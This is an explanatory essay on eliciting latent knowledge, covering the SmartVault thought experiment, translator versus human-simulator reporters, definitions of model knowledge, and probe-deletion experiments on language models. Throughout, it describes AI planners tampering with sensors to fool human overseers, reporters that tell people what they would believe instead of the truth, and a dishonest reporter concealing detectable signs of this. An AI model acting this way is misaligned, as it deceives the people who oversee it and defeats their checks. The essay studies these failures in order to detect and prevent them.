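# Defining a model's latent knowledge by the information it uses in its own predictions

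## Why the cost of extracting an answer does not show what a model knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report what it knows, including facts that humans cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the safety of advanced AI. The paper also gave the standard example, a model that predicts what a camera will show. Such a model may have to work out a good deal about the scene, but nothing in its training makes it put that information into words.

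Any solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) depends on what counts as knowledge. Under one definition, a model knows the answer to a question if a small, fast addition to the model can produce the right answer. Under the causal-role definition, a model knows a fact only if it uses information about that fact to make its predictions. The first definition is more natural for an engineer, who can count the addition's parameters and time how long it runs, but it can give the wrong result in the very cases that make ELK worth solving.

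### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and moving parts. The diamond's owner does not know how to operate them, so an AI system does. The core of the AI system is the predictor, a trained model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next if the system carries out that sequence. People judge how good some of the predicted videos look, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A planner searches over many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted video scores best according to this second model.

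Some sequences look good on video but have bad outcomes. The system might swap the diamond for a fake, or feed the camera a picture of an undisturbed room. Sensor tampering means making sensors show a good outcome that has not happened. The planner treats a safe diamond and a well-faked one alike because the judgments are based only on the video. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras that watch one another is sensible, but they do not want safety to depend on an endless race between new sensors and a system that searches for plans to defeat them.

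Yet the predictor correctly predicts that the faked video will keep showing a diamond after the thief has left with the real one, so its computation seems to use information about the tampering. People who could get at that information with a plain question ("Is the diamond still on the pedestal?") could reject the bad plans without understanding how they worked.

### Two reporters that fit the same answers

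The obvious tool is a reporter, an added component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about the world. People train it on their own answers about scenes simple enough for them to be sure what happened, including some with easily spotted tampering. They hope it will also answer correctly about scenes they cannot follow.

To see what such training might produce, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the values of some variables (the actions, the video), one can compute probabilities for the rest. The predictor's variables may differ from a person's. For example, it may have a variable for the contents of each point in space, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the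 vault" and "in the robber's pack".

A direct translator is a reporter that tells the person what they should believe by computing the person's variables from the predictor's. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space for the diamond and picks whichever of the person's options covers that place. A human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, reasons as a person would after watching that video, and gives the conclusion that person would reach.

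The two reporters agree on the training scenes, because people picked scenes they could judge correctly. They disagree only where the tampering is good enough to fool a person, and the training data contain no such scene, so both get the same score. If a labeller makes a mistake, the simulator scores better because it reproduces it.

Better labels help only up to a point. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then label the scene from inside knowledge. But a reporter would also match those labels if it searched a human-style model of the world more thoroughly than any onlooker. AI assistants could teach the labellers new science, but then the simulator could imitate a better-informed labeller. Christiano and colleagues see no guarantee that labellers with reasonable resources can learn everything the predictor has absorbed in training. If the predictor has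 learned an odd fact about how transistors fail that no labeller understands, a plan that exploits this fact will fool the simulator but not the translator.

In *ARC's first technical report*, its announcement of the work, the Alignment Research Center described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Researchers still usually frame the difficulty in terms of the two reporters, as in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restate ELK using causal influence diagrams, which describe how an agent's training environment relates to its picture of the world. They also consider it natural, but undesirable, for an agent to end up giving answers that people would evaluate as true instead of honest ones.

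None of this proves that training would produce a human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues do not claim that it would. They test training strategies through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a strategy, and the breaker describes a possible situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside. The builder then says which reporter the strategy should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. Unless the builder can show that the situation is incoherent, the strategy is rejected, however rare such situations may be.

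The breaker must also present a case where the bad reporter gives a clearly wrong answer to a straightforward question, even though the model clearly knows better. Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. A counterexample in this game shows that something can go wrong, but not how often it will.

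### Knowledge as cheap extraction

The training answers do not distinguish the two reporters, so one could try to distinguish them by elicitation cost, which is how many parameters or how much computation or training it takes to obtain a reporter that gives a certain answer. On the elicitation-cost definition, a model knows a fact if a reporter with a low elicitation cost gives the right answer about it.

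The definition fits the easy cases well. Suppose that one neuron in the predictor is active exactly when the diamond is in the room. A reporter need only read that neuron, and few people would deny that the predictor has the information. For a similar case in real models, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites work by Burns and colleagues, who found directions in a model's activations that recover information about truth without any supervision of those internal states. Reading off a direction means taking a weighted sum, which is about the least computation a reporter could use. Limiting the reporter's computation also prevents information it works out itself from being counted as the predictor's knowledge. With unlimited computation, it could crack an encrypted file whose contents the predictor never had.

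To make the definition exact, let *K* be the length of the reporter's program and *T* its running time. The model counts as knowing the answer to a question if some reporter that answers correctly has *K* + log *T* below a limit *L*. The reporter has to be right across many scenes, because for a yes-or-no question about a single scene, either a trivial program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct.

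Christiano and colleagues did not define a model's knowledge by how easily an answer can be extracted from it. They wrote that they "don't pretend to have a formal definition" of knowledge, which the essay *ELK Thought Dump* also notes, and relied on examples in which the model obviously knows. Their work did include a training penalty on reporters for complexity or running time. If two reporters fit the answers equally well, training with this penalty selects the one with the smaller penalty. Both the penalty and the definition assume that the truth is the easiest thing to extract from a predictor.

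### Where the simulator becomes cheaper

At first, the direct translator seems simpler than the human simulator. To answer even one question, the human simulator must contain a whole model of how a person thinks about the world and a procedure for reasoning with that model. The direct translator needs only instructions for finding the diamond among the predictor's variables, which are short when the predictor is small.

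The recipe can grow with the predictor, though. People may think in terms of solid objects while the predictor works with molecules, atoms, or fields. Each further layer can lengthen the translation from the predictor's variables to "how many people are in the room", and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound. The simulator doesn't use those variables. It needs the predicted video and a model of the person, who doesn't change as the predictor grows. Suppose the computation needed for translation keeps rising without limit with *N*, the size of the predictor's model of the world, while the computation needed for simulation depends on *H*, the size of the human's model. Then for a given *H* there is some *N* beyond which the simulator needs less computation than the translator. This holds even if translation takes only a thousandth of the predictor's computation, because that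 thousandth will exceed any fixed amount once the predictor is large enough.

Christiano and colleagues work through the comparison in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. In the example, this grid is the whole physical world, and its human inhabitants see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1000 by 1000. They explain changes in these counts using seven types of object. An object of type D, for instance, has size 5 and moves diagonally. "Active" objects grow and shrink at random, turn into "Stable" ones on 10% of steps, and emit a D on 2%.

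The predictor keeps a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid and discards every history that conflicts with the counts so far. Someone then asks for the probability that a D is in a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator has the exact cell pattern that corresponds to a D, and it adds up the probabilities of the remaining histories that contain that pattern there and then. The human simulator extracts the counts from those histories, runs the inhabitants' own inference over histories of objects, and reports the probability they would reach.

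The translator can easily recognize a pattern of five cells, but the patterns could be far larger. It has to store and check each pattern cell by cell, so its program length and running time grow in proportion to the number of cells. The inhabitants' rules about how objects move and decay grow more slowly than that. The work of inference does too, assuming that people who deal with larger objects also make coarser observations. For an object of a billion cells, the translator would need a billion-cell pattern, while the inhabitants could still describe the object as a thing that moves diagonally at speed 1. With large enough objects, the translator can be both longer and slower than the simulator.

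Suppose the predictor in the vault example is one for which the translator needs more resources than the simulator, and the limit *L* falls between the two amounts. Only the simulator is then allowed. When the tampering is well hidden, the simulator answers wrongly, and if no other reporter within the limit does better, the definition counts the predictor as ignorant of tampering that it took into account in predicting the video. Raising *L* enough to allow the translator still allows the simulator. Someone who already knew what had happened to the diamond could identify the translator as the right one, but people who need ELK do not know, and if they choose the reporter that needs fewer resources, they will choose the simulator. Tying *L* to the size of the predictor does not help, because a larger limit allows both.

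How much this matters in practice depends on how quickly translation becomes complex in real models. Christiano and colleagues concede that the ladder from objects down to fields is unrealistic and that a world of finite complexity could not extend it forever. But they thought it plausible that translation was already quite complex for the deep-learning models of 2021. For a predictor with a diamond neuron, the simplest reporter is the truthful one. The definition fails because what it counts as knowledge depends on how conveniently the predictor stores a fact, and even an awkwardly stored fact can guide a prediction.

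### Attempts to make the truth cheaper

Penalising a reporter's running time is more likely to favour the translator than penalising its length. The translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, whereas the simulator has to do the human's inference from scratch. But the labelled scenes may not require any inference hard enough for this to matter. Very hard problems, such as reading an encrypted message, could defeat both reporters and so favour neither. The translator can also be slow, because if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, even a brief look at many of them takes a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues left open the possibility that cleverly chosen training scenes would give the translator a lasting advantage in speed.

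They also tried penalizing reporters for reading the late stages of the predictor's computation. The simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last, while the facts about the diamond come earlier. The breaker responds with a careful thief who first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that saves computation by stopping as soon as it can settle either question will answer that the diamond is safe.

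Another penalty applies to reporters that would work with many different predictors. A simulator would, because it needs only the actions and the video from the predictor. It can avoid this penalty by spot-checking the predictor and giving nonsense answers if the check fails. The check adds little when the predictor is simple to describe, and even an enormous predictor can be simple to describe, like a physics with few laws and many atoms. Christiano and colleagues were less sure of their case against penalizing inconsistent answers across many scenes. They suspected that a bad reporter could easily learn to look consistent, but called that argument far from watertight.

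In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them by the counterexample that defeats them. Several start from two scenes with identical video, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The simulator gives the same answer for both scenes and the translator does not, so these proposals reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A reporter can earn this reward without translating if it uses the state as a random seed, the arbitrary number from which a program generates random choices. It estimates how probable each possible world would seem to a person who had seen the video, then uses the seed to choose one and answers accordingly. Its answers vary with the state, but the variation is unrelated to what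 happened to the diamond. Where simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this randomised simulator is also simpler and faster than the translator.

One prize-winning proposal trains a series of predictors, each a little more complex than the last, gives each its own reporter, and penalizes only the difference between one reporter and the next. Translation may well incur the smallest penalty for the simplest predictor, and each small update after that might preserve it. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that at some point acquires a second, quite different way of predicting and averages the two results. The translator then needs an entire new part at once. If that part is more complex than a simulator, adding a simulator for the new mode incurs a smaller penalty, and the reporter becomes a mixture that reports accurately on some of the predictor's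 computation and imitates people's answers about the rest.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining the "reasons for consistency" behind a reporter's answers. Their informal criteria for knowledge also depended on whether information about a fact helps the model predict.

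## Information a model uses and information it merely contains

The criteria come from an appendix on the meaning of "knowledge". In a counterexample, a model gives answer A to a question although another answer, A′, is right, and Christiano and colleagues look for strong evidence that the model knew A′ was better.

Let Z be the fact the question is about, such as whether someone has hacked the vault's camera. Some of the criteria make sure the question is fair. Z must be a fact about the real world with observable effects that people roughly understand, A and A′ must be very different answers, and the AI must understand how people use the relevant words. The other criteria concern the model's loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. Which predictions get a low loss must depend on Z. Some feature of the model's computation must be robustly correlated with Z, and that correlation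 must cause a lower loss. On the input in question, that feature must also make the loss on the model's output much lower in the real world than it would be in a world where A was the better answer.

Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and hacked the camera, and the predictor correctly predicts a picture of an undisturbed room. A working camera would have shown an empty pedestal, and the same prediction would have had a high loss. The predictor meets the criteria about features if it predicted the picture correctly because one of its features tracked the hack. Without the criterion about the particular input, a predictor that usually tracks hacking would qualify even if it missed this hack and was right by luck.

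Christiano and colleagues do not claim that these criteria are necessary, and they do not know how to test them in an arbitrary case. The criteria are not strictly sufficient either. A breaker could satisfy all of them and a builder could still argue that the model did not really know, and people would then have to judge. This was enough for the clear-cut cases they relied on. The causal-role definition goes further than the appendix by defining knowledge as meeting the criteria about features, so it also has to give sensible results in odd cases.

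### Three readings of "uses"

"Causally responsible" can mean several things. On the removal reading, a model uses information if deleting it from the computation changes the prediction. On the counterfactual reading, a model uses information about Z if its prediction would have scored worse if Z had been different. On the explanatory reading, a model uses whatever information appears in the best explanation of its prediction.

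All three exclude information that is stored but not used. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, describes a go-kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall, makes a small correction and keeps going, while recording all its sensor data on a hard drive. The hard drive ends up holding a detailed record of the track, but erasing that record would not change how the kart drives, and an explanation of the kart's driving would not include it.

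Flint's own test is a version of the counterfactual reading. Another go-kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of each turn, then plans its steering. If someone could freeze the world as this kart entered a right turn and swap in a left turn, the kart would take it worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along. It would already have partly committed to going right. The kart with the hard drive would perform the same in both cases. Flint proposes measuring how much a system has learned about its surroundings by how much worse it performs after such a swap.

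The comparison with "all along" rules out a predictor that ignores its input and always predicts a picture of the diamond. When the diamond is there, the prediction is right, and it would have been wrong had the diamond been gone. The bare counterfactual reading would therefore credit this predictor with information about the diamond that it does not have. Flint's test avoids this mistake because the predictor would do just as badly in a room that had been empty from the start. Christiano and colleagues avoid it by requiring that the low loss be due to a feature that tracks Z.

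The explanatory reading comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), an informal account of its later research. A predicted video of a safe diamond has a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form the image, several cameras give consistent views of it, and it hardly changes over time. The Alignment Research Center wants to explain this pattern from the model's weights and inputs, without appealing to the fact that people trained the model to match a world with stable objects. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, this explanation no longer applies. The picture now stays the same because the robber made the fake look like the original.

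This reading depends on an account of what an explanation is. The Alignment Research Center did not yet have one and hoped to build it from heuristic arguments. The other two readings are easier to test, but a small example shows why they are not enough.

### A vault with two sensors

Suppose a camera and a pressure plate monitor the pedestal. Let D be the event that the diamond is present, which has probability 0.9, and let T be the event that someone has tampered with both sensors. T has probability 0.01 when the diamond is gone and never happens when it is present, so its overall probability is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each sensor shows a safe diamond exactly when "D or T" is true, which has probability 0.901.

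The predictor computes D and T from the footage and the planned actions, combines them into "D or T", and predicts both sensor readings from the result. It also stores a feature U, whether it is raining outside, but no later step uses it.

A reporter could read any of these features directly, so they all count as the predictor's knowledge under the definition based on how difficult information is to elicit. To apply the removal reading, one can hold a feature at a fixed value and count how often the sensor predictions are wrong.

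| Feature | Wrong predictions when fixed at false | Wrong predictions when fixed at true | Share of safe appearances it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (diamond present) | 90% | 9.9% | 99.89% |
| T (tampering) | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.11% |
| "D or T" | 90.1% | 9.9% | 100% |
| U (rain) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The definition correctly excludes U, which can be decoded from the model but isn't used in its predictions. For the other features, the size of the effect depends on what replaces the deleted information. Fixing T at false has little effect, but when T is fixed at true, the predictor always predicts a safe appearance.

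The table also shows that use alone does not distinguish whether the diamond is safe from whether it looks safe. The predictor uses "D or T" at least as much as it uses D. But "D or T" is the answer to "Does the diamond look safe?", and a human simulator would give that answer when asked whether the diamond is safe.

What singles out D is its part in the agreement between the sensors. If each sensor independently showed a safe diamond 90.1% of the time, they would disagree on about 17.8% of occasions. In fact they never disagree. One can measure how strongly they vary together by their covariance, which is 0.901 × 0.099 = 0.0892. To see where this comes from, count each of D and T as 1 when true and 0 when false. They are never both true, so "D or T" equals D + T, and the covariance of the sensors is

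Var(D) + Var(T) + 2 Cov(D, T) = 0.0900 + 0.0010 − 0.0018 = 0.0892.

Without tampering, the presence or absence of the diamond would give a covariance of 0.09. Tampering alone would give 0.001. The negative term appears because the diamond is never present when tampering occurs. "D or T" explains all the agreement, but it doesn't explain why "D or T" is so often true. The reason is nearly always that the diamond is there. Tampering accounts for 0.001/0.901, or about 0.11%, of safe appearances.

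This result depends on the probabilities. If the diamond were there only half the time and thieves faked the sensors in 90% of the other cases, tampering would account for 47% of the cases that look safe, and D would no longer stand out. The Alignment Research Center therefore assumes a set of training scenes in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe.

The three readings do not all give the same result when the thief has succeeded, so that D is false and T is true. Changing D to true inside the predictor does not change the prediction, since the sensors would show a safe diamond either way. The prediction would also have been just as accurate if the diamond had really been in place. So on the removal and counterfactual readings, this prediction does not use the fact that the diamond is gone. It does use the tampering, without which the sensors would have shown an empty pedestal.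 On the explanatory reading, the predictor also uses the diamond's absence, because it predicts tampering only when the diamond is gone. Someone who relied on the counterfactual reading would do better to ask the predictor whether the sensors are working than whether the diamond is there.

Even if no training scene contains tampering, the predictor may give it some probability. The best explanation of the safe appearances will then include tampering as a rare cause, even though it contributes nothing in a scene where the diamond is present. The explanatory reading therefore has to identify which part of the explanation applies to the prediction at hand, as well as explain the general pattern.

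### Deleting what a probe reads

Experiments on language models mostly test the removal reading. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from a model's activations, then delete what the probe relies on and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The practice grew out of doubts about probes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that a probe can score well just by memorising words, and that Elazar and colleagues began deleting decodable properties to find out whether a model relied on them. Their 2021 experiments showed that a property can be easy to decode without being important to the model's task.

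Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, made the test finer-grained by examining individual features. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. An existing probe could read truth-related information from the model's activations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to break those activations down into 16,384 features, few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in each would shift the model between "True" and "False".

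The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, though this was more overlap than chance would produce. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The model kept giving valid answers throughout, so the deletions had not simply broken it.

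The larger effect of the shared features is not very surprising, because Tiwari and colleagues had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The more informative result is that the probe-only features had little effect on the answer, even though deleting them changed the probe's reading much more than deleting the shared features did. The gap was smaller, at 12.2% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe-only ones, when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other.

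Even the shared features may not represent whether a statement is true. In a test on 800 statements, deleting 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the model's accuracy did not improve. This would be expected if the features push the model towards saying "True" whether or not the statement is true. As with D and "D or T", showing that the model uses a feature does not establish what the feature represents.

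In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain why truth is especially hard to test in this way. They count an internal representation as belief-like only if the model tends to use it in the role appropriate to belief. For a grammatical feature, the expected effect of an edit is clear. If researchers change the model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely as the next word. Editing a belief has no single expected effect, because a model does better with true beliefs whether it aims to inform or to deceive, but gives different answers in the two cases. They suggest checking whether the model performs worse when researchers push a belief towards falsehood. For example, a model that no longer represents umbrellas as keeping people dry might recommend a newspaper for keeping off the rain.

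A change in behaviour must also match what the proposed explanation predicts. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) investigates why a small language model's accuracy temporarily falls below chance during training. One direction in the model's activations separates repeated from non-repeated cases. If the model's use of that direction were causing the errors, deleting it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290. The model may well use the information, but that use is not the cause of the below-chance accuracy.

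### When the same information is stored twice

A deletion that changes nothing is harder to interpret. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) reports that preventing Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models from writing along the directions found by probes made a negligible difference to how well they judged other models' answers. The paper treats this as evidence that the models do not use those directions, but allows that many equally good classifiers may exist and that each probe finds only one. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about a direction in Qwen-1.5B that carried statistically significant information but had no effect on behaviour when deleted.

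Redundancy weakens both conclusions. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a model stores a yes-or-no value *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves *h*′ = (0, *y*), and a new probe can still read *y* perfectly from what remains. If the rest of the model reads the first copy, the model fails even though the information is still there. If it reads the second, nothing changes even though the model depends on *y*. The deletion doesn't test whether the model needs the information in either case.

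To find out how common this is, Jiang trained five kinds of small model on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even (parity), combining permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting a probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

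Jiang then kept fitting probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe beat chance or the procedure reached a set limit. On the parity and permutation tasks, deleting a single direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed 78% to 98% of the models' above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and model, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9%. So the models were using information that had seemed unused when Jiang deleted only one direction. Two pretrained language models that Jiang fine-tuned on parity showed the same pattern. Pythia-160M lost 71% and Mamba-130M lost 89%, compared with less than 3% for random directions, though the losses varied widely between runs.

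The longer procedure is still not a complete test. In most of the pretrained runs, some of the information was still readable when the procedure reached its limit. Linear probes also miss information stored in more complicated ways, which may be why one small Mamba model kept solving the parity task after probes could no longer read the answer from the edited layer. Deleting too much is also a problem. On the bracket task, the procedure deleted 100 of the 128 dimensions in a layer, but deleting 100 random dimensions removed 59% of one model's above-chance accuracy. A drop in accuracy after such a large deletion is therefore weak evidence about what the model used the deleted directions for.

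These results mean that, under the causal-role definition, "removing the information" has to cover every copy of it. Suppose the vault predictor stored D twice and treated the diamond as present if either copy was true. Deleting one copy would change nothing, and a researcher who tested the copies one at a time would conclude that the predictor used neither. Setting both to false would make 90% of its predictions wrong. The counterfactual reading handles this case more easily, because if the diamond had been gone, both copies would have been false. But it concerns the fact, not where the model stores it, so it does not show where a reporter should look.

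### Facts that make no difference to the current prediction

A model can know things that are irrelevant to its current prediction. For example, the vault predictor may have learned that one of the doors sticks, and use this whenever a plan involves opening that door. Deleting this information would not change its predictions for plans that don't involve opening the door, but it would be strange to conclude that the predictor stops knowing the door sticks whenever it is given such a plan.

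The criteria of Christiano and colleagues suggest a way around this, because they distinguish whether a feature helps the model in general from whether it helps on a particular input. We can say that the predictor knows about the door because the information lowers its loss on some inputs, and that it uses this knowledge only on those inputs. Someone worried about tampering mostly cares whether the information helps on a particular input, since tampering is a danger only if it affects the predicted video.

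Information that a system never uses is a harder case. Flint describes a ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone else sees the map. No action ever depends on the map, so the ship contains no knowledge by Flint's swap test, yet anyone who boarded it would say that it did. Flint takes this as a counterexample to definitions based on action. In a comment on the essay, Charlie Steiner replied that people credit the ship with knowledge because they expect maps to be readable, even if nobody reads this one.

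A reader outside the system can use the map, just as a reporter could use U. That is a reason to value decodable information, but it does not show that the model knows it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the related point that a model's internal states may store relevant information without being states of knowledge. An awkward consequence of the causal-role definition is that U would become knowledge if another part of the vault predictor began using it to predict wet footprints, even with no change in how the predictor stores U. Deleting that part would make U mere information again.

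Philosophers have had a similar dispute about representation. Under Harding's 2023 proposal, as summarised by Herrmann and Levinstein, a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses it to perform its task, and it can misrepresent the property. Whether something counts as a representation therefore depends on the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. The objection is stronger for a general language model, which does very many things with what it has learned, than for the vault, where the predictor has a single task and people want to ask about facts that affect its predictions.

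A theft could also leave no trace in anything the model has to predict. Training would then not push the model to keep track of the theft, and under the causal-role definition the model would not count as knowing about it. Christiano and colleagues accept this limit, since their criteria require Z to have observable effects and to matter to the loss. In other cases, the effects are observable but the model arguably does not know their cause.

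### A predictor that models people

Some scenes may include people, and the predictor has to infer what they believe to predict what they will do. Suppose a guard watches the vault's camera and raises an alarm if the diamond seems to be gone. The predictor then has another feature, G, for whether the guard believes the diamond is safe. The guard sees only the camera's picture, so G is true exactly when "D or T" is true.

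The predictor uses G to predict the alarm. Fixing G at true would make it miss every alarm, and alarms occur on 9.9% of occasions. Replacing G with D would also cause errors, because the predictor would then predict an alarm after a successful faked theft, when the deceived guard raises none. To predict the vault and the guard, it has to track both what happened and what the guard mistakenly believes.

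This is a problem for any attempt to rule out a human simulator by requiring that a reporter's answers come from information the predictor uses. G agrees with D 99.9% of the time and lowers the predictor's loss, so a reporter that answered questions about the diamond by reading G would meet the requirement. It is reasonable to say that the predictor knows what the guard believes, but the definition counts both features as knowledge and doesn't determine which one answers the question "Is the diamond there?"

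Christiano and colleagues discuss a closely related problem, in which a reporter reuses the predictor's model of people. They think training the two together makes this almost inevitable. Their main counterexample is still a reporter that models people on its own, because stopping it from borrowing the predictor's model would not stop it from building one. They also doubt that having people inside the predictor would make the problem easier. A predictor that contains people cannot be very simple, which could help a penalty on reporters that would work with many different predictors. But a human simulator accounts for the human part of the predictor just as well as a direct translator does, and it may be simpler.

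The predictor works from causes to pictures, while a person who sees only the picture has to work back to its causes. Christiano and colleagues show how this difference can have a detectable effect. Suppose an action X looks innocuous but is a step towards corrupting the camera. When the plan includes X, the predictor assigns a probability of 49% to tampering and 1% to a successful defence of the diamond, and treats the two as independent. The diamond therefore appears safe about half the time. People don't understand what X does and give each outcome a probability of 1%, so when the diamond appears safe they consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely.

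Averaged over all the cases with X, the human simulator reports tampering 25% of the time and a safe diamond 25% of the time. It reports both only about 0.5% of the time, compared with about 6% if the two reports were independent. This is because tampering and a safe diamond are rival explanations of the same picture, so believing one makes the other unnecessary. A direct translator would show no such negative correlation. But a dishonest reporter could hide the pattern once it learned where people's expectations go wrong, and Christiano and colleagues note that it could do this with little extra computation, using a model only somewhat larger than the human one.

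The explanatory reading relies more directly on the order of causes. The presence of the diamond can explain why the camera and the pressure plate agree, but the guard's belief cannot, because it comes after the picture. The belief does explain why the alarm stays silent, so the choice of pattern to explain matters as much as the requirement that the model use the information. The diamond and the belief are harder to separate when beliefs affect later observations. A guard who thinks the diamond is safe may switch off the lights and go home, and both sensors may then register the empty, dark room. An explanation of those later readings should include both the guard's belief and the diamond.

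## Explaining a model's predictions with heuristic arguments

The explanatory reading depends on what counts as an explanation, a question the Alignment Research Center reached while trying to tell good reporters from bad ones. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Christiano and colleagues start from ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that a dropped object usually falls. People would reject a reporter whose answers regularly broke this rule, so the direct translator and the human simulator will both follow it. The translator's answers follow it because an accurate predictor must contain some structure that makes dropped objects fall, and the answers expose that structure. The simulator's answers follow it because the simulator searches for a story that fits the video and in which objects behave as people expect.

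A training method that could trace why a reporter's answers are consistent might therefore distinguish the two reporters even where their answers match. Christiano and colleagues thought this test would be hard for a bad reporter to cheat. If the reporter had worked out how to look consistent, its answers would often be consistent because it had reasoned about what the training process expects, rather than because of a fact about the predictor.

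They tentatively described a reason as a way of verifying that the answers are probably consistent. The crudest way is to run the whole computation on many inputs and look at the results, but there may be a much shorter way. Suppose one neuron represents "the diamond is in the room at 10 minutes", another represents "the diamond is in the room at 11 minutes", and a large weight connects them. That weight and some data on how active the neurons usually are show why the predicted diamond tends to stay where it is.

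Christiano and colleagues had three ideas for using reasons. Training could favour reporters whose consistency has a simple reason, or reporters whose consistency comes from facts about the predictor. It could also test the hypothesis that the predictor and the person are describing the same reality and that the reporter matches up the right parts of their two pictures. Consistent answers are normally evidence for this hypothesis, but not once someone notices that the reporter has searched for answers that would look consistent. This approach excited Christiano and colleagues most, though they admitted that they had no good account of what reasons are or how to use them.

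By November 2022 the Alignment Research Center was working almost entirely on this approach. In 2021 it had wanted to explain the consistency of a reporter's answers, but it now wanted to explain a regularity in the predictor's own output, such as a diamond that stays in view of several cameras. This kind of explanation concerns only the predictor, so people can look for one without first training a reporter. About a third of the organisation's research went into defining explanations, and another third into using them to recognise unusual mechanisms.

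### Mechanistic and teleological explanations

One explanation for why a predictor keeps showing the diamond is that people trained it to match camera footage in which diamonds stay put. The Alignment Research Center calls this a teleological explanation because it refers to the purpose of the training. A mechanistic explanation derives the behaviour from the model's weights and the distribution of its inputs. It can leave out the training because the weights and the input determine the model's output, however the weights came about.

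A teleological explanation doesn't help detect tampering. The model predicts that the cameras will show a diamond because training rewarded it for matching the cameras, and this explanation is the same whether the diamond is there or a thief has faked the picture. It is also the same for models that work in very different ways. A simple model might treat objects as basic and assume that their properties last, while a more complex one might track light and atoms, with the persistence of objects as a distant consequence. Only a mechanistic explanation shows which of these a given model does, and therefore what would have to be true in the vault for the usual explanation to apply.

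### Why a proof is too much to ask for

A short mathematical proof that a circuit always outputs 1 explains the output by identifying the features of the circuit that produce it, and it shows which changes to the circuit would preserve the result. But a proof also has to rule out every coincidence and hidden structure that could change the conclusion. If a predictor simulates physics in detail, the Alignment Research Center does not expect anyone to prove even that a diamond present at one moment is likely to be present at the next.

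In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) illustrate the difficulty with a frictionless pool table. Fifteen balls start at random places on the left half, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction, and the problem is to estimate the chance that most of them are on the left half after 20 seconds. The table's state is 60 numbers, two for the position and two for the velocity of each ball, and their joint probability distribution soon becomes too messy to describe. If we treat the balls as independent, we only need to track a distribution over the four numbers for a single ball. That distribution spreads out quickly, so after 20 seconds each ball is about equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the chance that most are on the left is also about 50%. The same calculation would work for 10²⁰ gas molecules.

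The estimate could still be wrong. If all the balls started out moving almost straight up and down the table, far enough apart to miss one another, they would never leave the left half. In a system rich enough for life to evolve, life could make an estimate of this kind much less accurate, so a proof that the estimate is accurate would have to show that life rarely evolves there.

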